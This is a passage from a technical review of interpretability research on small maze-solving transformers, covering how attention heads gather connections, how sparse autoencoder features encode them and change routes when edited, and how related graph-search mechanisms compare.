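Stan's heads attend one and three tokens back up to about position 100, and five and seven tokens back after that. For example, the separator at position 104 ends the 26th connection, whose cells are at positions 101 and 103, but the heads attend from it to positions 99 and 97, which hold the cells of the 25th connection. From there on, each separator gathers the connection before the one it ends.

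Because the list is shuffled, the same connection, such as (1,1) ↔ (1,2), may be stored at its own separator in one maze and at the next one in another. Looking for every connection at the separator directly after it would therefore give wrong results towards the end of a long list. If the shift happens exactly as described, the heads also gather the 25th connection twice and never gather the last one, since no separator follows it. The study doesn't report whether Stan recovers the last connection another way.

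The cause of the shift is unknown. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, and its last separator is at position 96, close to where the pattern changes. Any later separators in training must have come from the 6×6 mazes. The team's example of the shift runs to position 140, which corresponds to 35 connections, the number in a full 6×6 maze. If "sparse" means here what it meant for jirpy, no training maze was that long. Stan fails on mazes with more connections than those in its training data, and in the team's sweep only models with rotary positions could solve any of them. The shift may therefore be a symptom of unfamiliar length rather than part of a method that works, but no experiment has tested this.

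### How far the attention evidence goes

Terry shows no such shift, but its heads are harder to describe. At every separator, at least one of the four heads attends strongly to the cells one and three tokens back. The lengths of the vectors they write suggest that each head specialises in even or odd cells within some region of the lattice, though Spies and colleagues call this pattern much less striking than Stan's. It is reasonably clear that Terry's first layer gathers connections, but unclear which head gathers which cell.

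For both models, the team describes the attention patterns as typical of all the inputs it examined, but does not say how many it examined or give a score averaged over many mazes. This makes it hard to judge how often the heads miss a cell.

A larger limitation is that attention weights show where a head reads, but not whether the model's answer depends on what it reads there. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cautions that the weights do not always match a model's behaviour or the importance of its inputs. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) considers raw attention too weak as an explanation, so it tests the connections it finds by removing them and comparing the effect with that of removing random ones. A comparable test would disable Stan's heads 3, 5 and 7 at the separators and count how many mazes the model still solves. Spies and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs,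 but they measured the effect on the autoencoder's features rather than on the number of mazes solved.

### The same step in other networks

Other researchers have found much the same step in networks trained on other graphs, which strengthens the case for these heads. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a six-layer model that finds paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The model has one head per layer and solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The first-layer head copies the first node of each edge (the equivalent of a connection) to the position of the second node. Linear probes for the whole edge at that position scored 0.11 before the first layer and a perfect 1.00 after it, on a measure that penalizes both missed edges and false alarms. At the position of the first node they reached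 only 0.19, as expected, because that position cannot receive information from the token after it.

Zhu and colleagues instead began by designing a two-layer transformer on paper, with first-layer heads that copy both nodes of an edge to a marker at its end, and then trained a real one. In the attention map they present as representative, the marker gives nearly all its attention to those two nodes. Their design assigns one head to each distance from the marker, which suits their graphs because the edges have a direction and the order of the nodes matters. The order doesn't matter in a maze, and Stan's parity rule works whichever cell comes first. However, the rule depends on the grid, because two colours aren't enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours in a graph that contains a triangle.

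Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer models with rotary positions to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes, with the order of the nodes in each edge shuffled. One-layer models could not learn the task. In the two-layer models, second-layer heads attended to the markers of edges that contained the current node or the target, so the first layer must already have put information about the nodes there. The markers seemed to hold more than the names of an edge's two nodes, since edges close together in the graph tended to have similar vectors. In the four-head model, the distances between these vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances in a standard mathematical embedding of the graph's edges.

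Some networks gather the two nodes at a separator or end marker, and others at the second node. Either place works, because both nodes are available by then. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses the second node in its two-layer construction, whose first layer only copies from the preceding token. The paper also proves that on dense graphs with N nodes, the size of a single layer (heads × vector length × numerical precision) must grow at least as fast as N², while two layers need only about N log N. This large gap disappears for mazes without loops, because the one-layer bound grows with the number of edges and such mazes have fewer connections than cells.

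A graph's density may also affect which layers gather its connections. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) traced which components contributed to a five-layer model's predictions. The model combined many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2 when graphs were sparser, and relied more on layer 3 when they were denser. A 6×6 maze connects at most 35 of its 630 possible pairs of cells, which makes it far sparser than any graph in the study, so the result suggests that a maze model would gather connections early. However, the study's measure also covers the merging of several edges along a path, so it doesn't directly test the pairing step.

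A theoretical result from April 2026 suggests the opposite. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* analyses a simplified two-layer transformer whose solution depends on looking back from one node of an edge to the other. The network can represent this solution, but training on the next token alone moves it away from the solution, while training on several future tokens at once moves it towards it. Stan, Terry and the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues all learned to look back within a connection despite being trained on next-token prediction, so the obstacle in the simplified model is evidently not general.

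## What form do connection features take, and does the model act on them?

If the separators in Stan and Terry hold the maze's connections, changing what a separator holds should change the route. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had listed the causal role of such structures as an open question on the poster for their probing study. Spies and colleagues tested it by switching single connections on and off inside the two models. To do this without disturbing the rest of a 512-number vector, they first used sparse autoencoders to look for the direction that represents each connection.

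### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a vector

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in an activation vector x and rebuilds it as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction in the residual stream and an activation, a number that gives the feature's strength in the vector at hand. In the usual design:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

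x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here z lists the activations of all the features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, which amounts to:

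loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σₖ zₖ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the vector has entries, because networks may store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

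*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats sparse autoencoders as linear probes without known labels. Each row of the encoder computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, as a probe does, but the autoencoder is trained without labels for the maze's connections, so the researcher has to find out afterwards what the sum detects.

Spies and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each model on the residual stream just after the first layer. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, four times the number of entries in the stream. The sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.01, and training took about a million steps, with a technique that revives features that have stopped activating. On average, 20.9 features were active at once for Terry and 28.4 for Stan, or about 1% and 1.4% of the total. A 7×7 lattice has only 84 possible connections, so most of the features must serve other purposes. The most common kind of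 feature in both models was more diffuse than the connection features and harder to interpret. The team suspects that a higher sparsity penalty would have suppressed it.

A reconstruction that lost information could change the model's behaviour by itself, before anyone had switched a feature. The team therefore ran both models with the reconstruction in place of the original stream, and also with the stream set to zero. Their average errors on the tokens were:

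| | Original stream | Reconstruction | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 6.35 | 6.35 | 8.61 |
| Terry | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.52 |

This is good evidence for Stan and weak evidence for Terry. Setting the stream to zero removes all information about the maze but raised Terry's error by only 4%, so even a poor reconstruction would have had little effect on this measure. That may be because the average includes the adjacency list's tokens, which are largely unpredictable. The rollouts are more reassuring, since the team reports that the model behaved the same with the unaltered reconstruction as with the original stream.

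### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

The team next looked for which of the 2,048 features represented a given connection, such as (4,4) ↔ (4,5). They first compared the features in mazes with and without the connection. This worked for only some connections, because the relevant features changed by different amounts. Opening a connection also changes other things about a maze, including the path, which affects other features.

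Decision trees worked better. A decision tree classifies an example by asking a series of questions, such as whether the activation of feature 250 exceeds some threshold, and training selects the questions that best separate the two classes. For each connection, Spies and colleagues used 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. The tree received the feature activations at the separator that follows the connection. (A maze without the connection has no such separator, so those examples presumably came from the separators of other connections.)

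In Terry, a single feature was almost always enough to tell whether a connection was present. In Stan, the trees relied on two features, one specific to the connection and another, feature 1422, that appeared in the trees for all connections. The team describes feature 1422 as a somewhat generic separator feature, and calls this use of a combination of features to represent a connection a compositional code. A second autoencoder trained on Stan found the same kind of code, so the finding does not depend on a single training run. The difference between the models is unexpected because the work is divided neatly among Stan's attention heads but not among Terry's.

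The team speculates that Stan, which has learned position vectors, does not fully separate information about position from information about the maze. The autoencoder's loss offers some indirect support. If the generic part had the same strength at every separator, the autoencoder could have folded it into the 84 connection features, using one fewer active feature per separator without enlarging the dictionary. It kept a generic feature instead, which suggests that the strength of this part varies for reasons other than which connection the separator ends, and position is an obvious candidate.

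The number of features per connection may also depend on the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one trained on the same network might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. Stan's and Terry's autoencoders had the same size and sparsity weight, so these settings don't readily explain why the two models differ. But a larger autoencoder might merge Stan's two features into one, or a smaller one might split Terry's.

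### Why a single probe direction could fail

Stan's code suggests a reason why earlier attempts to intervene with linear probes had little success. Suppose the vector at a separator is roughly

x = g · s + c · d + other features

where s is the direction of the generic feature, d the direction of the connection feature, and g and c their strengths. A linear probe has only one direction. Its training rewards any difference that helps to tell separators with the connection from those without it, so if g differs between the two groups, the probe's direction will contain some of s as well as d. When a researcher adds this direction to another separator, both strengths change. The vector then contains the new connection, but with a generic part that may no longer be what later layers expect from a separator. With the autoencoder, the researcher can change c and leave g alone.

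Spies and colleagues think this accounts for the failures in models with learned positions, but they did not test it by comparing a probe's direction with an autoencoder feature at the same separators. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the published probes on jirpy read the map at the marker that opens the path. If the later layers take their connections from the separators, a change at the marker may have little effect, whatever its direction.

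### Do the heads write these features?

The team analyzed the attention heads and the autoencoder features separately, then compared them in two ways. First, it took the vectors that Stan's heads 3, 5 and 7 copy into a separator for the two cells of a connection. The team computed these vectors from the model's weights, with attention values averaged over 100 examples, and calculated their cosine similarity to the autoencoder's direction for the same connection. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

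The agreement was excellent, according to Spies and colleagues, but only after they had taken Stan's two-part code into account. For each connection they used the combination

connection feature − 0.6 × generic feature

and they chose the coefficient of −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity. Fitting a number to the result it is meant to test always flatters the result. Here the effect is probably limited. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in one direction or the other, and one coefficient cannot turn 84 unrelated pairs into good matches. What it can do is adjust a component that all the connection features share. To check how much that matters, one could compare the heads' vector for one connection with the autoencoder's feature for another. The similarity should be clearly lower for such mismatched pairs.

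For the second comparison, the team replaced one head's output at the separator of a connection with that head's average output in mazes without the connection, and measured how the connection's feature changed in 500 examples. This test needs no fitted coefficient. It also includes whatever the first layer's MLP does to the heads' output, which the cosine comparison leaves out, because the autoencoder reads the stream after the whole layer.

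In Stan, each head mainly affected the features for the parts of the maze that the attention analysis had assigned to it. In Terry, replacing the heads also had notable effects, but the team found no clear pattern. The team set each head's largest effect to 100% and scaled its other effects to match, so the results show which connections a head matters for, but not how much it contributes compared with other heads.

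### Switching connections on and off

Neither comparison shows that the rest of the model uses the features. For that, Spies and colleagues changed a feature's activation, put the altered reconstruction back into the residual stream, and let the model produce a path:

altered vector = x̂ + (new activation − old activation) · feature direction

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest activation observed in a small set of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made the change at every separator in the adjacency list, because a connection missing from the list has no separator of its own. They tested each connection on 200 examples, counting only mazes that the model had solved before the change. An intervention counted as successful if the model then behaved as though the connection had been added or removed.

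In the study's example, activating feature 250 in Terry made the model act as if (1,2) and (1,3) were connected, although the input still described a wall between them. Adding connections in Terry tended to work better than removing them, though the study charts success rates for each connection and gives no overall average. In Stan, adding a connection succeeded in 35% of cases, and removing one always failed.

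Stan fails on adjacency lists longer than those in training, but its 35% result means it could sometimes use an extra connection when the team added it to the activations instead of the list, which kept the sequence the same length. So its difficulty with longer lists comes at least partly from unfamiliar positions and not just from the number of connections.

The strength of the change matters too. In another version of the test, setting each added feature to a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well. For (4,4) ↔ (4,5), the highest activations shown are 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice the highest value for Terry and somewhat below the highest for Stan. A model that responds to the size of a feature, and not only to its presence, might well make mistakes in either case.

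The study reports no control with random features. Such a control would activate an unrelated feature, or push the stream equally far in a random direction, and count how often the model takes the expected route by chance. That should be rare for a long detour but may not be for a short one. In the nine-cell maze, where a wall separates (1,0) and (2,0), a model disrupted by the change might step from the origin to the neighbouring target, which would look like a successful attempt to open the wall. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the effects of such changes can vary from input to input and sometimes run against the intended direction, which is another reason to look beyond the average.

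### Why adding worked better than removing

Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformer may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This fits the input, which lists connections, not walls. But the two tests differed in several other ways, any of which could have produced the asymmetry.

One difference between adding and removing a connection is the size of the change. To add a connection to a full 5×5 maze, the team activated its feature at all 24 separators, whereas a real connection activates its feature at one. The later layers therefore received many copies of an added connection. Removing a connection in effect changed a single separator, since the feature was almost always exactly zero at the others.

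Removing a connection feature also leaves the two cells side by side in the adjacency list, so later layers might recover the connection from the vectors at those positions. Nothing in the input contradicts an added connection in the same way. Adding the feature therefore tests whether it is enough to change the route, while removing it tests whether the model needs it. If the model had a second source for the same information, adding the feature would change the route but removing it would not, even if the model normally used the feature.

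The mazes themselves create another difference. In a full acyclic maze, an added connection closes a loop, and its effect on the route depends on where it lies, as the nine-cell maze shows:

| Connection added | Shortest route from (1,0) to (2,0) |
|---|---|
| none | 7 steps |
| (1,0) ↔ (2,0) | 1 step |
| (1,0) ↔ (1,1) | 5 steps |
| (1,1) ↔ (2,1) | 5 steps |
| (0,1) ↔ (0,2) | 7 steps, by either of two routes |

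In the last case, a model gives a correct answer whether or not it uses the new connection, so a fair test has to leave out such cases.

Removing a connection from an acyclic maze is even less useful, since it either leaves the route unchanged or leaves no route at all. The team therefore had to start its removal tests from mazes with an extra connection and check whether the model returned to the longer route when the team turned the feature off. For this to work, the model first had to find the shortest path in a maze with a loop, although it had trained only on mazes without loops.

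The extra connection made the adjacency list longer than Stan could handle, so the model failed on the starting mazes regardless of what was then done to the feature. Stan's removal score therefore reflects input length and doesn't show whether the model needs the connection features.

A researcher could avoid most of these problems by swapping features, deactivating a connection's feature at its separator and activating another connection's feature there. In the nine-cell maze, the swap could replace (0,0) ↔ (0,1) with (1,0) ↔ (1,1). The altered maze would still be acyclic, with a single route of five steps. The connection list would stay the same length, and only one separator would change. Researchers could run this test on Stan as well as Terry. Comparing the swap with deactivation alone and activation alone would show whether activating a feature really has the stronger effect.

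### How reliable are sparse autoencoder features?

Since Spies and colleagues published their study, other researchers have found serious weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues examined whether the features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be split further. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2, a language model. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions themselves and found that many features could be split. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

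The maze result does not depend on a canonical set of features, because if activating a feature opens exactly one connection, that is a fact about the model even if another autoencoder would divide the vector differently. However, Leask and colleagues do undermine the contrast between one feature in Terry and two in Stan, at least until someone repeats the analysis with other dictionary sizes.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the features autoencoders find are real. They built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance in the vectors. So a good reconstruction, like the one for Stan, is little evidence that the features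 are the right ones. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features. Connections should be easier to find than the experiment's rare features, because all connections are common and occur about equally often.

The same study compared trained autoencoders with versions that had parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. One test edited a language model's activations to change specific facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. A version whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.73, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72. Successful interventions therefore don't prove on their own that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and do not reject the method itself.

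This objection applies less to the maze interventions than to the test on facts. That test selected a whole set of features to transfer, and many imperfect directions can add up to a good one. Spies and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Among 2,048 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given connection would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it, so a purely random dictionary should be poor at switching single connections. The near-random version could do better because it let directions move up to 37 degrees from their starting points, and versions with completely fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. This argument rests only on geometry, but repeating the interventions with a partly random autoencoder would show how much of Terry's success depends on learned features.

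Even a meaningful feature can point partly in the wrong direction. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model whose MLPs add up only a few known vectors at a time, as sparse autoencoders assume. The closest autoencoder directions had an average cosine of 0.465 with the true vectors. Transcoders, which learn to compute an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709. With a cosine of 0.465, a change of length 1 along a feature moves the activation 0.465 in the intended direction and almost 0.89 in other directions. If Stan's features were this inaccurate, the 35% would understate how much the model relies on its connections. But Stan's features may well be more accurate, because it has room for all 84 connections at right angles to one another, whereas the language model had to fit 8,192 vectors into 256 dimensions.

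Board games offer the closest comparison, because the correct features are known there too, but the evidence from them is mixed. Robert Huben reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites this report among the studies that have "shown to recover board states", although the report's title hardly supports that description. Cao, Hindupur and Ba also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activation moves from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, their score ranked the two correctly about 68% of the time in the original stream and about 75% in the best of eight autoencoders. They leave causal tests to future work.

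Results for chess are more favourable. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that earlier work recovered properties such as piece locations with high fidelity. The results may disagree partly because studies use different measures. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes between rebuilding the board from the features and finding features that each match one property of the board. An autoencoder that spread each property over several features could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Terry's features meet the second, stricter standard, since one feature is nearly enough to identify each connection.

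The check against known connections is a strength of the maze study. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studied a chess model, also did not rely on reconstruction error and tested its features against 93 labelled properties of the board. *Steering LLMs?* reports that steering a model with such features can outperform simple baselines. The criticism therefore does not overturn the maze result, but it does mean that support for the result comes from the interventions and the agreement with the heads, and hardly at all from the quality of the reconstruction.

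### Do the models have a causal map?

Spies and colleagues state in the title of their maze study that transformers "use causal world models". They take their definition from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who describe world models as "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations" of a model's input domain. The representation must reflect the structure of the environment, here the connections of the maze. The model must also use the representation, so that changing it changes what the model does.

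Terry's separators meet the first condition, but only modestly. Together, they contain a feature for each connection in the maze, so a reader could draw the maze from them, but this adds little to what the adjacency list already provides. Othello-GPT has to compute from the moves which discs have changed colour, whereas the first layer of a maze model only has to join two cells that are already paired in the input. The separators contain no information about which regions are connected through several steps, or which corridors are dead ends, unless other features supply it.

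Earlier probes had left the second condition open, and the interventions on Terry support it by showing that connection features can change the route. The removal tests were less successful and hard to interpret, so they do not establish that all of the model's information about the maze passes through those features. For Stan, the evidence is limited to the 35% of cases in which adding features worked.

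As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated these interventions on another maze model. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* cites the causal result in its survey of earlier work but doesn't test it. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) lists probes and causal interventions as possible extensions of its maze experiments. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) changed the attention patterns, but not the connection features, of a transformer that solves mazes by repeatedly updating its state. Making attention diffuse in one of the model's two kinds of update left 87.9% of cells correct but only 0.1% of mazes fully solved, on average over five trained models. This confirms that such a model needs focused attention to solve mazes, but doesn't show what it stores about them.

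The most relevant later test is in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Other researchers had thought this model's map was incoherent. Beckmann et al. got their best features for the intersections from differences between average activations, and did not use sparse autoencoders. When they shifted the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the goal, its next move reached the goal in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They also inserted the feature for an intersection, gave the model a move, and looked for the intersection feature that grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the feature for the intersection at the other end of the street.

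Beckmann and colleagues also compared the effect of repairing the activations behind illegal moves with that of equally large changes in random directions, a control the maze study lacks. Their results make it more credible that a transformer can act on an internal map, but they do not replicate the maze study. Manhattan stays the same from one ride to the next, so the taxi model can store the map in its weights, while a maze model has to build a new map for every input. The map was also not enough to guide the taxi. The model had a separate signal for the direction of the goal, and when Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the moves remained legal but the model had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

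## How does the model get from connections to a route?

Connections determine which steps are legal. At a fork, more than one step is legal but only one leads to the target, so a model needs something besides its map to choose between them, as the taxi model did. Following a corridor is much easier because each cell has only one connection apart from the one just used. The model can look up the current cell's connections and exclude the previous cell.

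The nine-cell maze shows the difference if the path must go from (0,0) to (2,0). The first step can be to (0,1) or (1,0). The cell (1,0) is directly above the target, but a wall separates them and (1,0) is a dead end. The correct route takes six steps, going through (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,1) before reaching the target. The only other choice on this route is at (1,2), where the path could wrongly turn up to (0,2).

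### First steps and jumps through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested single predictions and complete rollouts separately. For the single predictions, they gave the model the maze and the correct path up to some point, then checked the next token. These are jirpy's results on depth-first mazes, with 256 mazes of each size:

| | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| First step from the origin correct | 86.7% | 60.2% |
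| Random path token correct | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| Rollout exactly correct | 82.4% | 29.3% |
| Rollout never crosses a wall | 84.0% | 29.7% |
| Rollout ends at the target | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The first step is the hardest because the origin usually has two open sides and no earlier step rules one out. On the 6×6 mazes, 34 first steps and 45 rollouts were wrong. A wrong first step always makes the rollout wrong, so if both tests used the same mazes, about three quarters of the failed rollouts began with one. Hallway was also less accurate on the first step in forkless 6×6 mazes, where that step is the only choice. It got 71.5% of first steps right, compared with 97.3% of tokens chosen at random between the two ends of the path.

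Jirpy's 86.7% is still well above chance. A solver that knew every wall but picked at random among the origin's open sides would be right about 55% of the time, since most cells have two open sides and a few have one or three. But a random path token usually lies in a corridor, so the 98.0% is weak evidence about forks further along the route.

The gap between 82.4% and 99.2% is 43 rollouts that ended at the target without following the correct path. In an acyclic maze, the only legal way to do that is to take a wrong turn and come back, and at most four rollouts did so. At least 39 others went through a wall or jumped to a non-neighbouring cell. Jirpy had evidently learned to end paths at the target more reliably than it had learned to get there legally. This may be because every training path was a shortest path, so none entered a dead end and backed out.

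On 7×7 mazes, jirpy's first steps were barely better than a random choice among open sides, yet almost all rollouts still ended at the target. At least 176 of the 256 made illegal moves to get there. The larger lattice is probably not the whole problem, because on forkless mazes jirpy did better at 7×7 (52.7% exactly correct) than at 6×6 (38.7%). But a full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, while jirpy's training mazes filled at most a 6×6 part of the lattice, which holds 35. The drop may therefore come from inputs longer than those in training as much as from harder choices.

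### Which heads favour the next cell?

To find the components that help with these predictions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution. A logit is the score a token receives before the model turns scores into probabilities. It is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a vector for that token. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, the score can be split into one share for each head. The team estimated the share of head h in layer l as:

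C(l,h) = average of LayerNorm(R(l,h)) · (E(c) − r(c))

R(l,h) is the head's output, rescaled by LayerNorm as it would be at that point in the model. E(c) is the embedding of the correct next token, and r(c) is the average embedding of all other tokens. If a head's output has a dot product of 3 with the correct token's embedding and an average of 1 with the others, its contribution is 2.

The team's choice of r(c), which it calls uncommon, is an average over many cells and markers. A head that raised the scores of both branches at a fork equally would still get a high value, because both would stand out against that average. Finding a head that favors the correct branch would require comparing that branch with the wrong one. The method also measures only a head's direct contribution to the final score, so it can miss an early head whose output later heads use.

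The method identified several heads in hallway. The most informative, which the team calls an adjacency head, is head 3 in layer 5, the last layer (numbering starts at zero). In 200 examples, it attended overwhelmingly to cells one path step from the current cell, so its attention depended on the walls. The little remaining attention went to cells at other odd path distances. Neighbours on the lattice are always an odd number of path steps apart, even with a wall between them. For example, (1,0) and (2,0) are seven steps apart. The head therefore seems to attend somewhat to neighbours behind walls too.

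An adjacency head supplies candidates for the next step but cannot choose among them. Even in a corridor, the cell just visited and the cell ahead are both adjacent to the current cell, so some other component has to rule out going back.

Head 2 in layer 1 attends to the marker that closes the target section. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later head, which they did not identify, uses this to find the target, one token before the marker. They suggest the model then uses the target's position to choose which way to go at forks and to recognise the end of the path. Head 0 in layer 5 attends to earlier mentions of the current cell, mainly in the target section. It could detect when the path has reached the target, since the current cell appears in that section only if it is the target.

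### What the Tuned Lens adds

In the Tuned Lens results for jirpy, described earlier, connected cells begin to score higher than cells behind walls after layer 2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found that after the first layer, the vectors already indicated fairly well whether the next token would be a cell.

This shows the model narrowing its prediction to legal steps, but not when it picks the right one, because the total for connected neighbours includes the wrong branch and the cell the path came from. Comparing the correct branch with the wrong one at each layer would show that, but the study does not report this comparison.

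All this evidence is correlational. The team describes its attribution analysis that way and left ablations, which disable a head and measure the effect, to future work. The findings also come from different models, since probes can read a map in jirpy, but the adjacency head is in hallway, where the probes found no clear map.

### The missing step from map to fork

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a circuit that a maze transformer uses to choose the correct branch at a fork from its map. Spies and colleagues showed that connection features, which first-layer heads help to write, can redirect a path, but they did not show how later layers use these features to choose a branch. *One Model, Two Roles* found that its recurrent maze solver relies on attention to nearby cells in one kind of update and to more distant cells in the other. That model fills in the whole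 30×30 grid at once, and the study did not trace how it chooses a branch at a fork.

The taxi model of Beckmann and colleagues is the closest case in which researchers have tested how a model selects its next move. The model represents the direction of the goal in a plane of the residual stream, which works like a compass. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, removing this plane cut the share of rides that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane made no difference.

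Heading straight for the target works much less well in a maze than in Manhattan. From (0,0), it would lead straight down towards (2,0) and into the dead end. This strategy could still explain some of jirpy's success, if the correct first step leads towards the target more often than away from it. Comparing jirpy's accuracy on mazes where that step leads towards the target with its accuracy on mazes where it leads away would show how much jirpy relies on direction.

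Researchers have worked out more complete mechanisms in transformers trained on abstract graphs. Three of these could also solve mazes, under certain conditions.

### Backward chaining from the goal

The six-layer model of Brinkmann and colleagues, trained on binary trees, finds the next step by working backwards from the goal. The first layer joins the two nodes of each edge and copies the goal to the current position. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the edge that leads to the node reached so far and copies that edge's starting node. The model climbs the tree one level per layer until it reaches the current node, and the last node before that is the next step. A model with L layers can cover L − 1 edges this way, so this one can cover five.

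The team tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a model's computation with the same part from another input. According to the hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between two trees that share that node. They measured the effect as

recovered performance = (loss after replacement − random loss) / (normal loss − random loss)

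where 1 means the replacement did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1. This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because a head that did something else would have broken the prediction.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at token positions whose own content it no longer needs, then joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect on paths of five, and a considerable effect on longer ones.

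Each edge in the trees points away from the root, so every node has only one parent and there is only one route back to the root. Connections in a maze have no direction, so working backward can lead to a fork. From (2,0), the chain runs through (2,1) and (2,2) to (1,2), where it could continue to (0,2) or (1,1). A maze model would have to follow both branches or already have information about which cell is nearer the origin. The target also comes after the adjacency list, so the separators cannot hold information that depends on the target. When the model predicts the first step in the nine-cell maze, only four positions can contain information about the target: the target itself, the marker after it, the path marker and the origin at the start of the path.

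That restriction also limits how far a finding from *From Memories to Maps* (2025) could apply. The paper studied transformers that learn from rewards within their input, in tree-shaped mazes. Positions that stored past steps contained a decodable tag marking steps on the route between the root and the reward, and the tags seemed to spread outwards from the reward. In the token mazes, such tags could appear only after the target, not at the separators.

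If jirpy worked backwards at a single position, its twelve layers would cover eleven steps, and its accuracy should fall on longer paths. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that its accuracy was roughly constant across path lengths. But a baseline that follows corridors and guesses at forks also had roughly constant accuracy, so path length may be a poor measure of how hard a path is to find in these mazes.

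When the goal was too far away, the tree model's last two layers favoured children of the current node that had children of their own. A maze model could use a similar shortcut by counting how often each cell appears in the adjacency list. For example, (1,0) appears only once, so it is a dead end, and a model at (0,0) could reject it without finding a route to the target. A test of route-finding therefore needs forks where both branches are long.

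### Merging sets of reachable cells

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method than climbing one step per layer, with a range that can double at every layer. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with one-way edges and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. They designed the training graphs to make shortcuts useless and to require looking up to 20 steps ahead. The model learned the task almost perfectly.

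In the method that Saparov and colleagues reconstructed, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, the position attends to a node at the edge of its set and merges that node's set into its own. To find these steps, the researchers altered attention weights and parts of the input one at a time, and kept the operations that affected the prediction. In almost all the examples they examined, they could trace an unbroken chain of merges from the nodes on the path to the output. They found no such chains in an untrained model. Dai and colleagues give a small example of the same kind of step, in which their model combined the edges (4,5) and (5,7) to predict 5 on the path 4, 5, 7.

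For the route from (0,0) to (2,0), the scheme would start after an earlier layer has paired the cells of each connection, and it would treat the two exits from (0,0) separately.

| Merging layers | Range | Newly reached through (0,1) | Newly reached through (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 1 | 2 steps | (1,1) | none |
| 2 | 4 steps | (1,2), (0,2), (2,2) | none |
| 3 | 8 steps | (2,1), (2,0) | none |

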